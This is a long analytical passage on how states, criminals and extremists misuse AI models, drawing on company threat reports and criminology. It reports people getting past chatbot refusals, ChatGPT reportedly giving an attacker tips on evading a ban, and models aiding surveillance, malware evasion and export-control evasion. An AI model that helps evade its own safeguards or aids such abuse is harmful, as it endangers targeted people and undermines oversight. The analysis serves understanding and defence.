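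By September, Google's findings were mixed. One China-linked group tried to design an agent that could observe a target, reason about what to do and carry out searches, but CyberInsider reports that it never got past trying to build the framework. In the same period, a criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a mass password theft in under six hours. If a state's resources mattered most, we'd expect the opposite. But these are only two cases, and a spy agency may reject an agent that a thief would use, because a clumsy one could expose its spying.

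Other state-linked groups used AI for more ordinary tasks. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes a Chinese group that used language models to profile important targets and to draft and translate messages that would sound local. An Iranian group used them to find email addresses and translate pretexts. This fits the expectation that states want AI for language help and to save staff time, though a fraud gang would use it in much the same way.

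In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

### Spies who want to go unnoticed

The most detailed state case in Anthropic's September report is a Russian-speaking operation that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group other researchers have linked to the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, and learned about one of the maker's unannounced products.

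The group also targeted travellers. It broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests, so that guests who connected would reach its servers and receive malicious software. It then used the stolen guest records to pick out people with ties to Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

The group also used AI to stay hidden, since a spy whom the victim notices may lose the source for good. Its agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until the products missed it. When the group took over WhatsApp accounts, it suppressed read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice someone copying their conversations. Extortionists, by contrast, have to contact their victims to earn anything, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in the same report put stolen data on a public website to force a victim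 to pay.

This comparison comes close to separating motive from ability. Both groups could direct AI through most of an attack and handle many victims, but they wanted different things and used AI differently. The contrast is imperfect, because the ShinyHunters affiliates also created new credentials to keep their access when victims changed the old ones. Still, a model based on skill alone would not predict the effort the Russian group put into secrecy.

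The motive is much harder to identify in another of Anthropic's espionage cases. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, targeted about 50 organisations around the world. Their teams of agents searched security products for unknown flaws, and one of these efforts found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen more agents regularly downloaded public American military documents and other material that a state's intelligence service would want.

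Yet all of the operators' hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China. One operator was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The operators may have been working for the state, building a reputation, practising, or all three. The scheduled agents kept collecting while their owners were away, so the volume of material is weak evidence that anybody read it.

### Propaganda and its audience

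An influence operation tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine that used Claude and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. The scale runs from one to six, where one means the content stays in a single community on a single platform.

| Target or subject | Who ran the operation | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
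| Central African Republic | A Russian state-directed influence group | Daily radio and online content | 4 |
| Iran's policies and opponents | Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans and posts in several languages | 3 |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and the war in Sudan | A person linked to United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake accounts, testimony for the UN | 3 |
| Bangladesh | One person promoting a party out of power | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
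| Six continents | A French advertising firm | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition movement | Fake accounts, a cloned activist's account | 2 |
| Kenya | One person, who also marketed retail brands | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

All three rated operations that Anthropic ties to governments scored three or four, but only one of the other five scored as high as three. The government-linked operations probably scored higher because they had better ways to distribute their content, not because it was better written. The Russian group in the Central African Republic had a radio station, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded in 2017, according to an investigation by the project All Eyes On Wagner. Anthropic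 found the widest genuine reach where state media carried the content.

In the ninth operation, staff and contractors working for Russian state media had Claude write articles, captions and scripts. One Telegram post that matched Claude's text exactly had about 2,000 views, and some of the text went out on air. The broadcaster would have had an audience without AI, so its ratings measure the operation's reach but not how much AI added to it.

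Anthropic gave Iran's operation a three because friendly channels repeated the material, but that rating doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. Anthropic found no sign that the Bangladeshi stories spread beyond the accounts that posted them, though their creator had aimed them at rural people with limited literacy and boasted that nobody knew the news was fake.

OpenAI reported similar results two years earlier, in May 2024, for five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of which rated higher than two. Together, these findings are reasonably consistent evidence that AI does not easily win propagandists an audience. But Anthropic closed several operations before they could build a following, and both companies have an interest in showing that the propaganda they failed to prevent did little damage.

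The French firm's fake news sites show why unread propaganda continues. Without AI, writing the 8,913 articles at an hour each would have taken one person more than four years of full-time work. With AI, each article is so cheap that the firm hardly needs readers, as long as a client pays. Anthropic suspects that customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo commissioned some of the work, but couldn't confirm who they were.

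Clients and managers may also accept activity in place of influence. The Turkish company built a dashboard that counted the likes and views its own fake accounts produced, with a setting for how many artificial views each politician should receive. One request was for a million views for Malaysia's prime minister. The Russians in the Central African Republic had Claude write scoring rules for their staff's articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. In June 2025, OpenAI described a network, probably Chinese, whose operators had ChatGPT write a performance review explaining how they had set up and run the operation.

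States seem willing to keep running influence operations that rarely find a real audience. One is Spamouflage, a Chinese network that the research company Graphika named in 2019 and that was among the five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report. It had run for years before language models became cheap, so AI cannot be the reason it lasted. It probably lasted because nobody in charge needed it to earn money.

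But states aren't the only actors that keep going without results. The people whom Hughes and colleagues found filling websites with text also produced more pages when their income fell, and the French and Turkish companies sold influence for profit. An advertising firm with a paying client doesn't need readers any more than an official with a quota does, so whether an operation continues without results depends on who pays for it and what they count. A direct test would compare how long states and criminals keep up failing operations, but the companies that ban these operations usually can't observe them afterward.

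### Files on dissidents

A government can get what it wants from surveillance without any public reaction. Axios describes the tasks governments give Claude as a way to spy on dissidents, politicians, journalists and human rights activists, and argues in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that better models make this easier for any government that wants to do it. The cases Anthropic reports involve both building surveillance tools and reading what they collect.

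In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to design Lakana 360, a system for the state intelligence service that can monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It captures calls and texts, flags people who use encryption and infers who may be meeting in secret. It can also recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards (Al-Monitor, *Weapons, spyware and AI scams*, 2026). The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Banning the account didn't stop the system, which runs on the agency's own computers with local models.

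In Iran, two units linked to the security services used Claude to build tools around a shared database called Arman. Each person's file has space for their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab marked "action". One unit said it had profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The other made a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected the identities of social media users.

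One of the units also had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and identify 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds each, reading those tweets would have taken one person about 431 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks. Saving this much labour changes whom a government can afford to watch. An agency will follow someone if the chance that they matter, multiplied by what it would gain from knowing, exceeds the cost of following them. If that cost falls a hundredfold, the agency can follow people who are a hundred times less likely to matter.

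The Chinese cases cover both prominent and ordinary people. One group of accounts compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, noting each person's scandals and possible points of leverage. According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office producing thousands of investigations a month. After Claude refused an earlier version of the request, a police academy student got it to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean summoning them for interrogation or stopping them from petitioning.

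Anthropic says that in nearly every case the targets were communities that these governments had long persecuted, so AI doesn't seem to have changed what the governments wanted. It may have let them watch more people within those communities, which would be consistent with the lower cost, but the report has no figures for how many people the agencies followed before they had AI.

A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic spent several days using Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on military units of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It declined some requests, including one for covert interrogation.

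The operator also picked out people under financial stress and people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Only a state can use such relatives as leverage, because it controls the police where they live. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, and doesn't say whether anyone accepted the offer of payment.

Much of the Chinese use of AI was routine. One contractor, probably serving government clients, turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings that scored each item for political sensitivity and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for its daily reports on overseas dissidents. These uses match the expectation that officials want to produce a lot and save staff time. Outsiders cannot tell whether the briefings made China's government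 any safer, and officials may not be able to either.

### Weapons on a small team's budget

Six of Anthropic's cases concern conventional weapons, meaning weapons that aren't nuclear, chemical or biological. (The biological cases raise different questions and belong with the discussion of violent extremists.) Most of the users in these six cases worked for manufacturers, research institutions or other organisations close to a state, and one group was freelance. No government ministry made the requests directly.

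| Where | Who | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | A weapons engineering cell | Guidance software for a rocket and missiles |
| Russia | Probably freelance developers | Software for a swarm of attack drones |
| China | Probably someone at a defence manufacturer | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system |
| China | A military-industrial researcher | Software for jamming radar and ranking air-defence targets |
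| Russia | A procurement manager at a design bureau | Buying European goods through other countries |
| China | A defence intelligence writer | Research on microwave weapons and their suppliers |

The Yemeni cell managed several copies of Claude, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. It test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The cell had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, so it could continue some of the work after Anthropic banned its accounts.

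The Russian developers designed their drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. They claimed funding from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't verify this, and the group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Their immediate motive could have been pay, patriotism or interest in a difficult problem.

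The default scenario in the Chinese researcher's software consisted of 12 sites in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and missile batteries. The manufacturer's apparent employee spent much of the time on a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and had Claude act as a hostile reviewer of each draft. Approval is only one step in getting a weapon built, but faster paperwork may bring the weapon closer.

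In every weapon design case, the people already had the relevant hardware and expertise, and Claude supplied software and documents. As with fraud, the other steps limit how much AI helps, because the team still has to buy parts, build a rocket and find somewhere to fire it. AI may help more with a problem that only software can solve, such as steering a drone in the last seconds of flight.

Export controls blocked the goods that the procurement manager wanted. Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and drafted enquiries that hid the end user. It also used browser agents to compare prices for about 40 items per tender. The operation was hard to detect because most of the work was clerical and each request looked innocent by itself.

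These cases also show the limits of what we can infer from a sponsor's motive. A government wants a weapon, a manufacturer wants a contract and a freelancer may want the next payment, but all of them benefit from faster coding. They want to complete a few difficult projects with fewer people, not repeat an offence thousands of times as a fraudster does.

### North Korea

North Korea is hard to classify because its government steals to raise revenue. Google found that a North Korean group it calls Midnight Neptune increasingly used AI to support cryptocurrency theft, SecurityWeek reports. Another North Korean group asked Gemini for technical help "multiple days a week", according to CyberScoop, including new malware code when it got stuck during an operation.

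North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Anthropic (2025) found that such workers used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work. Some apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. North Korea used to train these workers for years, which limited how many it could place, and AI eased that limit.

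Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regime can train 100 workers a year, but AI lets it place 500 people with little training. Its income will grow fivefold only if it can also find 500 false identities, 500 ways to receive wages, and people abroad who will take delivery of company laptops. Some of these are easier to buy than training, but employers who learn what to look for will make all of them harder to get. More applicants using the same methods might also make one another easier to detect.

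Unlike most fraudsters, the workers may do real work for their salary. Money may not be their only aim, since a job can also give them access to passwords.

North Korean thieves belong with criminals if we sort actors by immediate motive, since successful thefts bring in measurable income, but with states if we sort by final purpose, since the money supports a government under sanctions. The workers may mainly want to meet a quota, like the captives in scam compounds. Immediate motive is probably more useful for predicting how they use AI, because a unit with a revenue target has a reason to drop a tool that doesn't make money, even if it works for a state.

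North Korean thieves differ from other criminals mostly because their government protects them. Foreign police can't arrest someone in Pyongyang, and the government can wait months for a large theft because it doesn't depend on one job to pay its staff. These advantages in opportunity and resources may explain the patience of North Korean operations better than any unusual wish for money.

### Do resources explain it?

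John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, assumes that every attacker now uses AI in some way, ITPro reports. If so, neither motive nor resources can explain who adopts it, and it is more useful to compare the tasks that different attackers give it.

Resources partly explain the pattern. The Russian espionage group built a system of agents that a small agency would struggle to match. States also have things that AI can't supply, such as radio stations, identity records and the power to arrest people, so the same text is far more dangerous when a security bureau has it than when a private stalker does.

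But a state's wealth doesn't predict adoption in any simple way. In Mali, a poor country, one consultant with a Claude subscription built a national surveillance system for a state agency. China has plenty of analysts and still used AI to do their work. AI gave Mali engineering capacity it lacked and let China do an existing job with fewer people, so both poor and rich states had a reason to adopt it.

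Access doesn't separate them well either. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but people there have reached it through VPNs, foreign phone numbers and resellers. The ban may have kept out less determined users, but it pushed some others towards models that companies can't monitor, since people who can't get one good model can usually get another.

Motive is better at explaining what states ask for. A thief could have used Lakana 360's phone records to find people to defraud, but would have had no reason to flag citizens who use encryption. Most thieves also wouldn't pay for testimony at the UN or care whether a Syrian recruit could report on a Uyghur unit. These differences are more in targets than in methods, though. Knowing that a government wants to watch its critics doesn't help much in predicting whether it will use one consultant or a hundred agents.

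The stronger claim, that states tolerate failure for longer than criminals do, needs evidence from inside the agencies. An agency would differ from a criminal if it kept paying for articles after its own figures showed that almost nobody read them. Such records sometimes leak, and performance reviews written with ChatGPT may be among the more revealing.

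## Have violent extremists and other ideological offenders gained?

Violent ideological offenders were predicted to gain little from automation because they usually plan to carry out an attack once, whereas a government can use AI on hundreds of files a day. But extremists also publish, recruit, harass and break into computers, and AI may be more useful for some of these activities than for others.

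### Why violent groups keep to familiar methods

Dolnik (2016), in *Terrorist Innovation*, counts even improving an existing capability as innovation, and still concludes that terrorists mostly copy and adapt. They change their technologies in small steps and never use completely new ones. Caution makes sense because a group can lose members and secrecy if a new weapon fails, while attacks with a knife or a van get plenty of publicity.

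Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* studied how suicide attacks spread by comparing groups that adopted them with groups that never did. It found that adoption depended on how much a group would have to reorganise itself to carry them out and on its links with other groups. Most evidence about AI covers only the extremists who used it, so it can't show how they differed from those who didn't.

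A group can adopt a chatbot with almost no reorganisation, so by Horowitz's reasoning chatbots should spread faster than suicide attacks did. Doctrine doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either. ICSR's *Understanding Salafi‑Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (2021) explains that these groups regard technology as neutral, so owning a mobile phone is no sign of a person's beliefs. A study of drones published by GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, found that jihadists had made little effort to justify them in religious terms, though they had debated weapons of mass destruction at length. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the study's general model, in which goals, leadership and ideology influence whether a group wants to innovate, but the group also needs technical skill and access to materials to do so.

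A cause's expectations of its followers may limit their use of AI more than its doctrine does. Someone who stays at home while a machine does the work makes no personal sacrifice, and people who attack for a cause also need an audience to know who did it and why.

### Propaganda and recruitment

Propaganda is the easiest part of extremist activity to automate, because one text can reach any number of people and its readers need not know who wrote it, though extremists, like states, still have to find those readers. According to the German broadcaster DW, propaganda was the main extremist use of AI for three or four years. EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* (2026) reports that the European Commission's count of terrorist incidents fell from 120 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. These figures give no sign that more propaganda quickly produced more violence,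 but it may take years to have any effect.

Recruitment takes conversation, and the chatbot that Gressel and colleagues tested kept up a false friendship for a week. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that terrorist chatbots "could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", as another GNET article reports. In the best-known case, a man whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend. That case involved no recruiter, and no movement had built the chatbot. Evidence that any group has automated its recruitment is much harder to find.

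### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Evidence about planning has grown faster. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one case, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026, accusing them of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI.

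Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives a wider count of more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count includes mass violence with no political cause. The deaths occurred in attacks where somebody used AI, and some or all of them might have happened without it.

Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that, in the plots and attacks in its database for that year, people used AI to learn, to create pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

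Eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier without alerting the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes an investigation that found ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. The tips helped the attacker keep using ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT made the shooting deadlier. Lawsuits against OpenAI may establish more.

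AI may also have played a part in planning two other attacks, in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. As people use chatbots for more of what they once looked up elsewhere, investigators will find chatbot use in more attackers' histories, whether or not it made any difference to the attacks.

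Tests show that chatbots can give relevant help. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and judged that about a third of the answers gave useful help beyond what an easy web search would find. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, these tests are good evidence of plausibility and some evidence of performance. They don't show how many would-be attackers could act on such answers.

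So far these cases fit the prediction, which allowed for attackers who learn something from a chatbot. The people involved asked questions and, as far as the published accounts show, did the rest themselves.

### An armed group with AI units

The most serious challenge to the prediction comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. The interviewees said that both main factions had set up units to question chatbots, turn the answers into advice for commanders and manage paid accounts. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they sent their questions up the ranks.

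Former members described more powerful explosives and better-planned attacks. One recalled a force of 200 fighters that lost 60, and said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and doesn't claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. People who took part in a battle may also credit AI with lessons they would have learned from the losses anyway. HSToday says foreign operatives gave training between 2023 and 2025, but ADF Magazine, a military publication about Africa, says the interviewees were last involved in 2024. If both are right, the interviewees' accounts of the 2025 training are second-hand.

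Even so, the prediction was too broad. It was based on an attacker who acts once, but Boko Haram attacks repeatedly, so advice that saves fighters in one raid is useful in the next. In that respect the group is closer to an army, or even a fraud gang, than to a lone gunman. The condition set for refuting the prediction was more attacks after a group handed its planning to agents. The study doesn't meet it, because the former members described people consulting chatbots and Juelich didn't count attacks. But the study shows that an ideological group can have a strong practical interest in AI.

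Horowitz's findings fit the case well. Islamic State contacts brought laptops and trained Boko Haram commanders in person, so the knowledge spread through links between groups. One session trained about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. But Boko Haram also created new units for a tool that hardly required them, perhaps because its leaders wanted to control who used it.

Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, expects other groups to follow. European security services had not reported a comparable change. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and described the terrorist threat as persistent rather than fundamentally transformed. But most of those reports date from 2025, before many of the known chatbot cases.

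### Do cybercriminals pass their tools to extremists?

Extremists could also get AI from criminals who already know how to use it, and Neves (2026) argues in the GNET article *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that this is happening. Cybercriminals are well ahead of extremists in using AI, and extremists can buy tools from them through crime-as-a-service. Some people also belong to both groups, especially in the Com, a loose online network whose members hack, extort and arrange violence. The Com includes 764, a sextortion group, and some members of the hacking groups Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$ also belong to nihilistic extremist groups, which promote violence without much of a political programme.

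Neves found AI tools on sale in these extremist channels. Sellers offered help with doxxing (publishing someone's private details), swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's home) and producing child sexual abuse material. One tool still in development would supposedly scan databases for "victims".

This is good evidence that the tools are on offer, but weak evidence that extremists use them. The tools may be as disappointing as WormGPT and its imitators, and Neves reports no sales figures or seized devices. Shared membership is also ambiguous, since a teenager who extorts people and posts extremist symbols may have both interests without passing any knowledge between groups.

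Other evidence points to different routes. Boko Haram learned from fellow jihadists, and the attackers in the documented plots mostly seem to have used ordinary chatbots. Neves reports that Islamic State supporters have asked one another for advice on models without safeguards, which suggests that some of them want the criminals' tools but don't yet know how to use them.

The argument is most convincing for the Com, which Neves links to at least 5,040 people or organisations harmed in five years. The harm ranges from extortion to murder, and the total doesn't separate out cases involving AI. The advertised tools mostly serve harassment, and the buyer of a program that finds victims still has to torment them personally. If members do use the tools this way, their behaviour will fit the prediction about harassers.

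### One person against political parties

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an ideological offender who gained a great deal. In spring 2026, one French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. The intruder got into at least 14 of the 42 targets.

In one break-in, AI agents copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The intruder combined stolen data with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers, and published a search engine on the dark web. Anyone who found it could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

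The same report describes another French-speaking operator, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who also turned leaked French data into a searchable service, and who ran a shop for stolen payment cards. Both operators could build software and automate much of their work, but the affiliate sold what they had stolen, while the first operator exposed political opponents. This comes fairly close to comparing offenders with similar skills and different motives, though Anthropic doesn't measure their skills and they may differ in other ways. Motive explains their choice of victims and what they did with the data much better than it explains their use of AI.

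The politically motivated intruder had as much reason to automate as a thief, because each name added to the search engine made it more threatening. The value of scale to ideological offenders can therefore depend on whether they want to expose thousands of people or carry out one attack.

### Biologists without a known motive

The users in the five biological cases in Anthropic's report were working scientists, mostly with links to states. One sought help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and another spent weeks planning research on bird flu in mammals. A third user had Claude draft a complete application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two worked on venoms and toxins.

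All of this could be used for medicine as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, described the cases as state-sponsored, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions that concern it and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

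Even knowing each scientist's motive might not show whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought their work was basic or defensive. A state can use skilled people who don't share its aim, which a lone attacker can't do.

The cases also provide little evidence of large uplift. Anthropic judged that its older, weaker models gave the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help. The drafted application saved more work, but its author still needed a laboratory. These people were skilled and may not have wanted to hurt anyone, whereas the attackers who consulted chatbots wanted to kill and knew far less.

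### The arithmetic of a rare motive

The danger of mass-casualty attacks comes from people who have both the motive and the ability to carry them out. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people want to kill on a huge scale and 1% of them are able to, there are 10 potential attackers. If AI raises that share to 5%, there are 50.

The ability requires knowledge, materials and practical skill. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 have the knowledge, 10% have the materials and practical skill, and neither makes the other more likely. Then 10% of 10%, or 1%, have both. If AI raises the share with the knowledge to 50%, the share with both rises to 5%. Even if AI gave everyone the knowledge, the share with both couldn't pass 10%, because only 10% have the materials and practical skill.

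Now suppose that each capable person has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in any year. With n such people, the chance of at least one success in 20 years is

1 − 0.999^(20n)

| People with the motive | AI | Able to attack | Chance of a success in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 10 | 18% |
| 1,000 | Yes | 50 | 63% |
| 100 | No | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | Yes | 5 | 10% |

Even if AI makes people five times as likely to be capable of a massacre, 100 people who want to commit one would include fewer capable attackers with AI than 1,000 would without it. A tenfold error in the number of people with the motive would therefore matter more than AI's effect on ability, and nobody has a reliable count. Motive matters more here than in fraud because so many people want money that half of the would-be fraudsters could still reach most victims. Halving the number of people who want a massacre would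 roughly halve the danger.

The motive to cause an epidemic is probably rare, because most violent movements want territory, followers or revenge on particular people, and an epidemic would kill their own side too. Jihadist debates about weapons of mass destruction suggest that some supporters had doubts. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to such weapons, although Boko Haram's use of AI was still conventional. Al-Qaeda had the wish and the money to develop chemical and biological weapons but lacked the ability, and years of trying never led to a serious attack. Easier access might also encourage people who had never seriously considered such weapons.

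The risk in any one year is low because few people have the motive, but a single successful attack could kill more people than decades of ordinary terrorism. In the table, AI raises the chance of a successful attack over 20 years from 2% to 10%, even when only 100 people have the motive. Two decades without such an attack would be the most likely outcome with or without AI, so it would be weak evidence that AI had made no difference.

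## Which safeguards work against which motives?

AI companies can make it harder to commit a massacre, defraud strangers or torment a former partner, even though they can't reduce the number of people who want to. One branch of criminology has long taken this approach to burglary, car theft and obscene phone calls. Its research also bears on the main doubt about AI safeguards, that people who can't get what they want from one model will go to another.

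### Changing the setting

*Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) describes measures that change the circumstances of a specific kind of crime without trying to reform or punish the people who commit it. They make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or more difficult to excuse. A steering lock makes a car harder to steal, and a sign saying that shoplifting is stealing takes away an excuse. Among AI safeguards, refusals make misuse harder and monitoring makes it riskier. A bank that freezes a fraudster's account takes away the reward.

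Clarke warns against concluding from offenders' presumed motives that a type of crime can't be prevented. Obscene phone calls, for example, might have seemed unpreventable until phone companies introduced caller identification in New Jersey. But Clarke also says measures must suit offenders' motives and methods. A 1984 US law required manufacturers to mark the parts of car models at high risk of theft. Harris and Clarke argued that the law was bound to fail, partly because thieves took most of those models for joyriding, and joyriders don't sell parts.

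### Do blocked offenders go elsewhere?

Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to an obstacle by changing their target, place, time, method or type of crime. Clarke gives several examples. When New York's buses began requiring exact fares, robberies fell on the buses and rose in the subway. After new British cars were fitted with steering locks, thefts of older cars rose. In Sweden, however, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no increase in the other crimes they thought the fraudsters might turn to.

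Guerette and Bowers reviewed the evidence in 2009. They started with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures and found 102 that had looked for displacement or for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where the measure doesn't apply. Two reviewers examined each of these checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, gives the results:

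| What offenders might have changed | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was found in only about a quarter of the checks. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the measure usually prevented more crime than it moved to nearby places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of measures covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

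These figures may be too hopeful for AI. Nearly half of the checks looked for effects in other places, and these checks also found most of the diffusion. Without them, displacement appeared in 28% of checks and diffusion in only 17%. Switching to another chatbot after a refusal takes seconds, whereas a burglar has to get to know a new neighbourhood. Researchers can also miss displacement, and the Center gives the example of offenders who switch to internet fraud.

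The Center expects offenders who want money to look for other crimes that pay as well, and expressive offenders to be less likely to switch. The review doesn't break its figures down by motive, so they don't test this. Clarke suggests that many obscene callers had been calling particular women they knew, which would explain why they didn't start ringing other parts of New Jersey. A man fixated on one woman has little reason to choose another victim, but he may well look for another way to reach her.

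### Attacks for rent

The closest online test of these ideas involves booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. For $10 to $20 a month, a customer can flood someone's internet connection with traffic and knock it offline. Most victims seem to be home users, probably people playing games, and attacks increase during school holidays. Many customers therefore seem to be young people who hold a grudge or want to win a game, much like casual users of nudify apps.

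In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks that booters unwittingly ran through decoy machines. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and the time of year. They then compared periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions with police actions and other events.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
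|---|---|---|
| FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| HackForums, a large forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |

The researchers identified the falls first and then looked for explanations, so some of the matches could be coincidence, and they are cautious about cause and effect. But wide-ranging action had a longer effect than closing one site, as we would expect if customers could easily find another.

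Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper method, online advertising. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts telling young people in the UK who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. During 2017, the trend line for attacks had a slope of 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the United States. During the campaign, the slope fell to −0.1 in the UK and rose to 6.8 in the United States. Attacks in the UK began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped.

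Collier and colleagues think the adverts kept newcomers out by challenging a common belief that booting is harmless and practically legal. In Clarke's terms, the adverts removed an excuse. A British court also sentenced a 19-year-old over a booter that December, but they found that British attacks fell for only three weeks afterwards, so the sentence can hardly explain six months without growth. In a later study, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) examined seven police campaigns in six European countries and found mixed short-term effects. Adverts may work on people who don't realise they are committing a crime, but one good result in Britain isn't enough to rely on.

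Sellers and customers reacted differently to later takedowns. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that police seized about 60 web addresses in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. More than half of the booters in the first wave returned, typically within about 20 hours, but they received 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Attacks around the world fell by 20% to 40%, then recovered after about six weeks as smaller services grew. All the booters seized in the second wave returned, and that wave had almost no effect on attacks.

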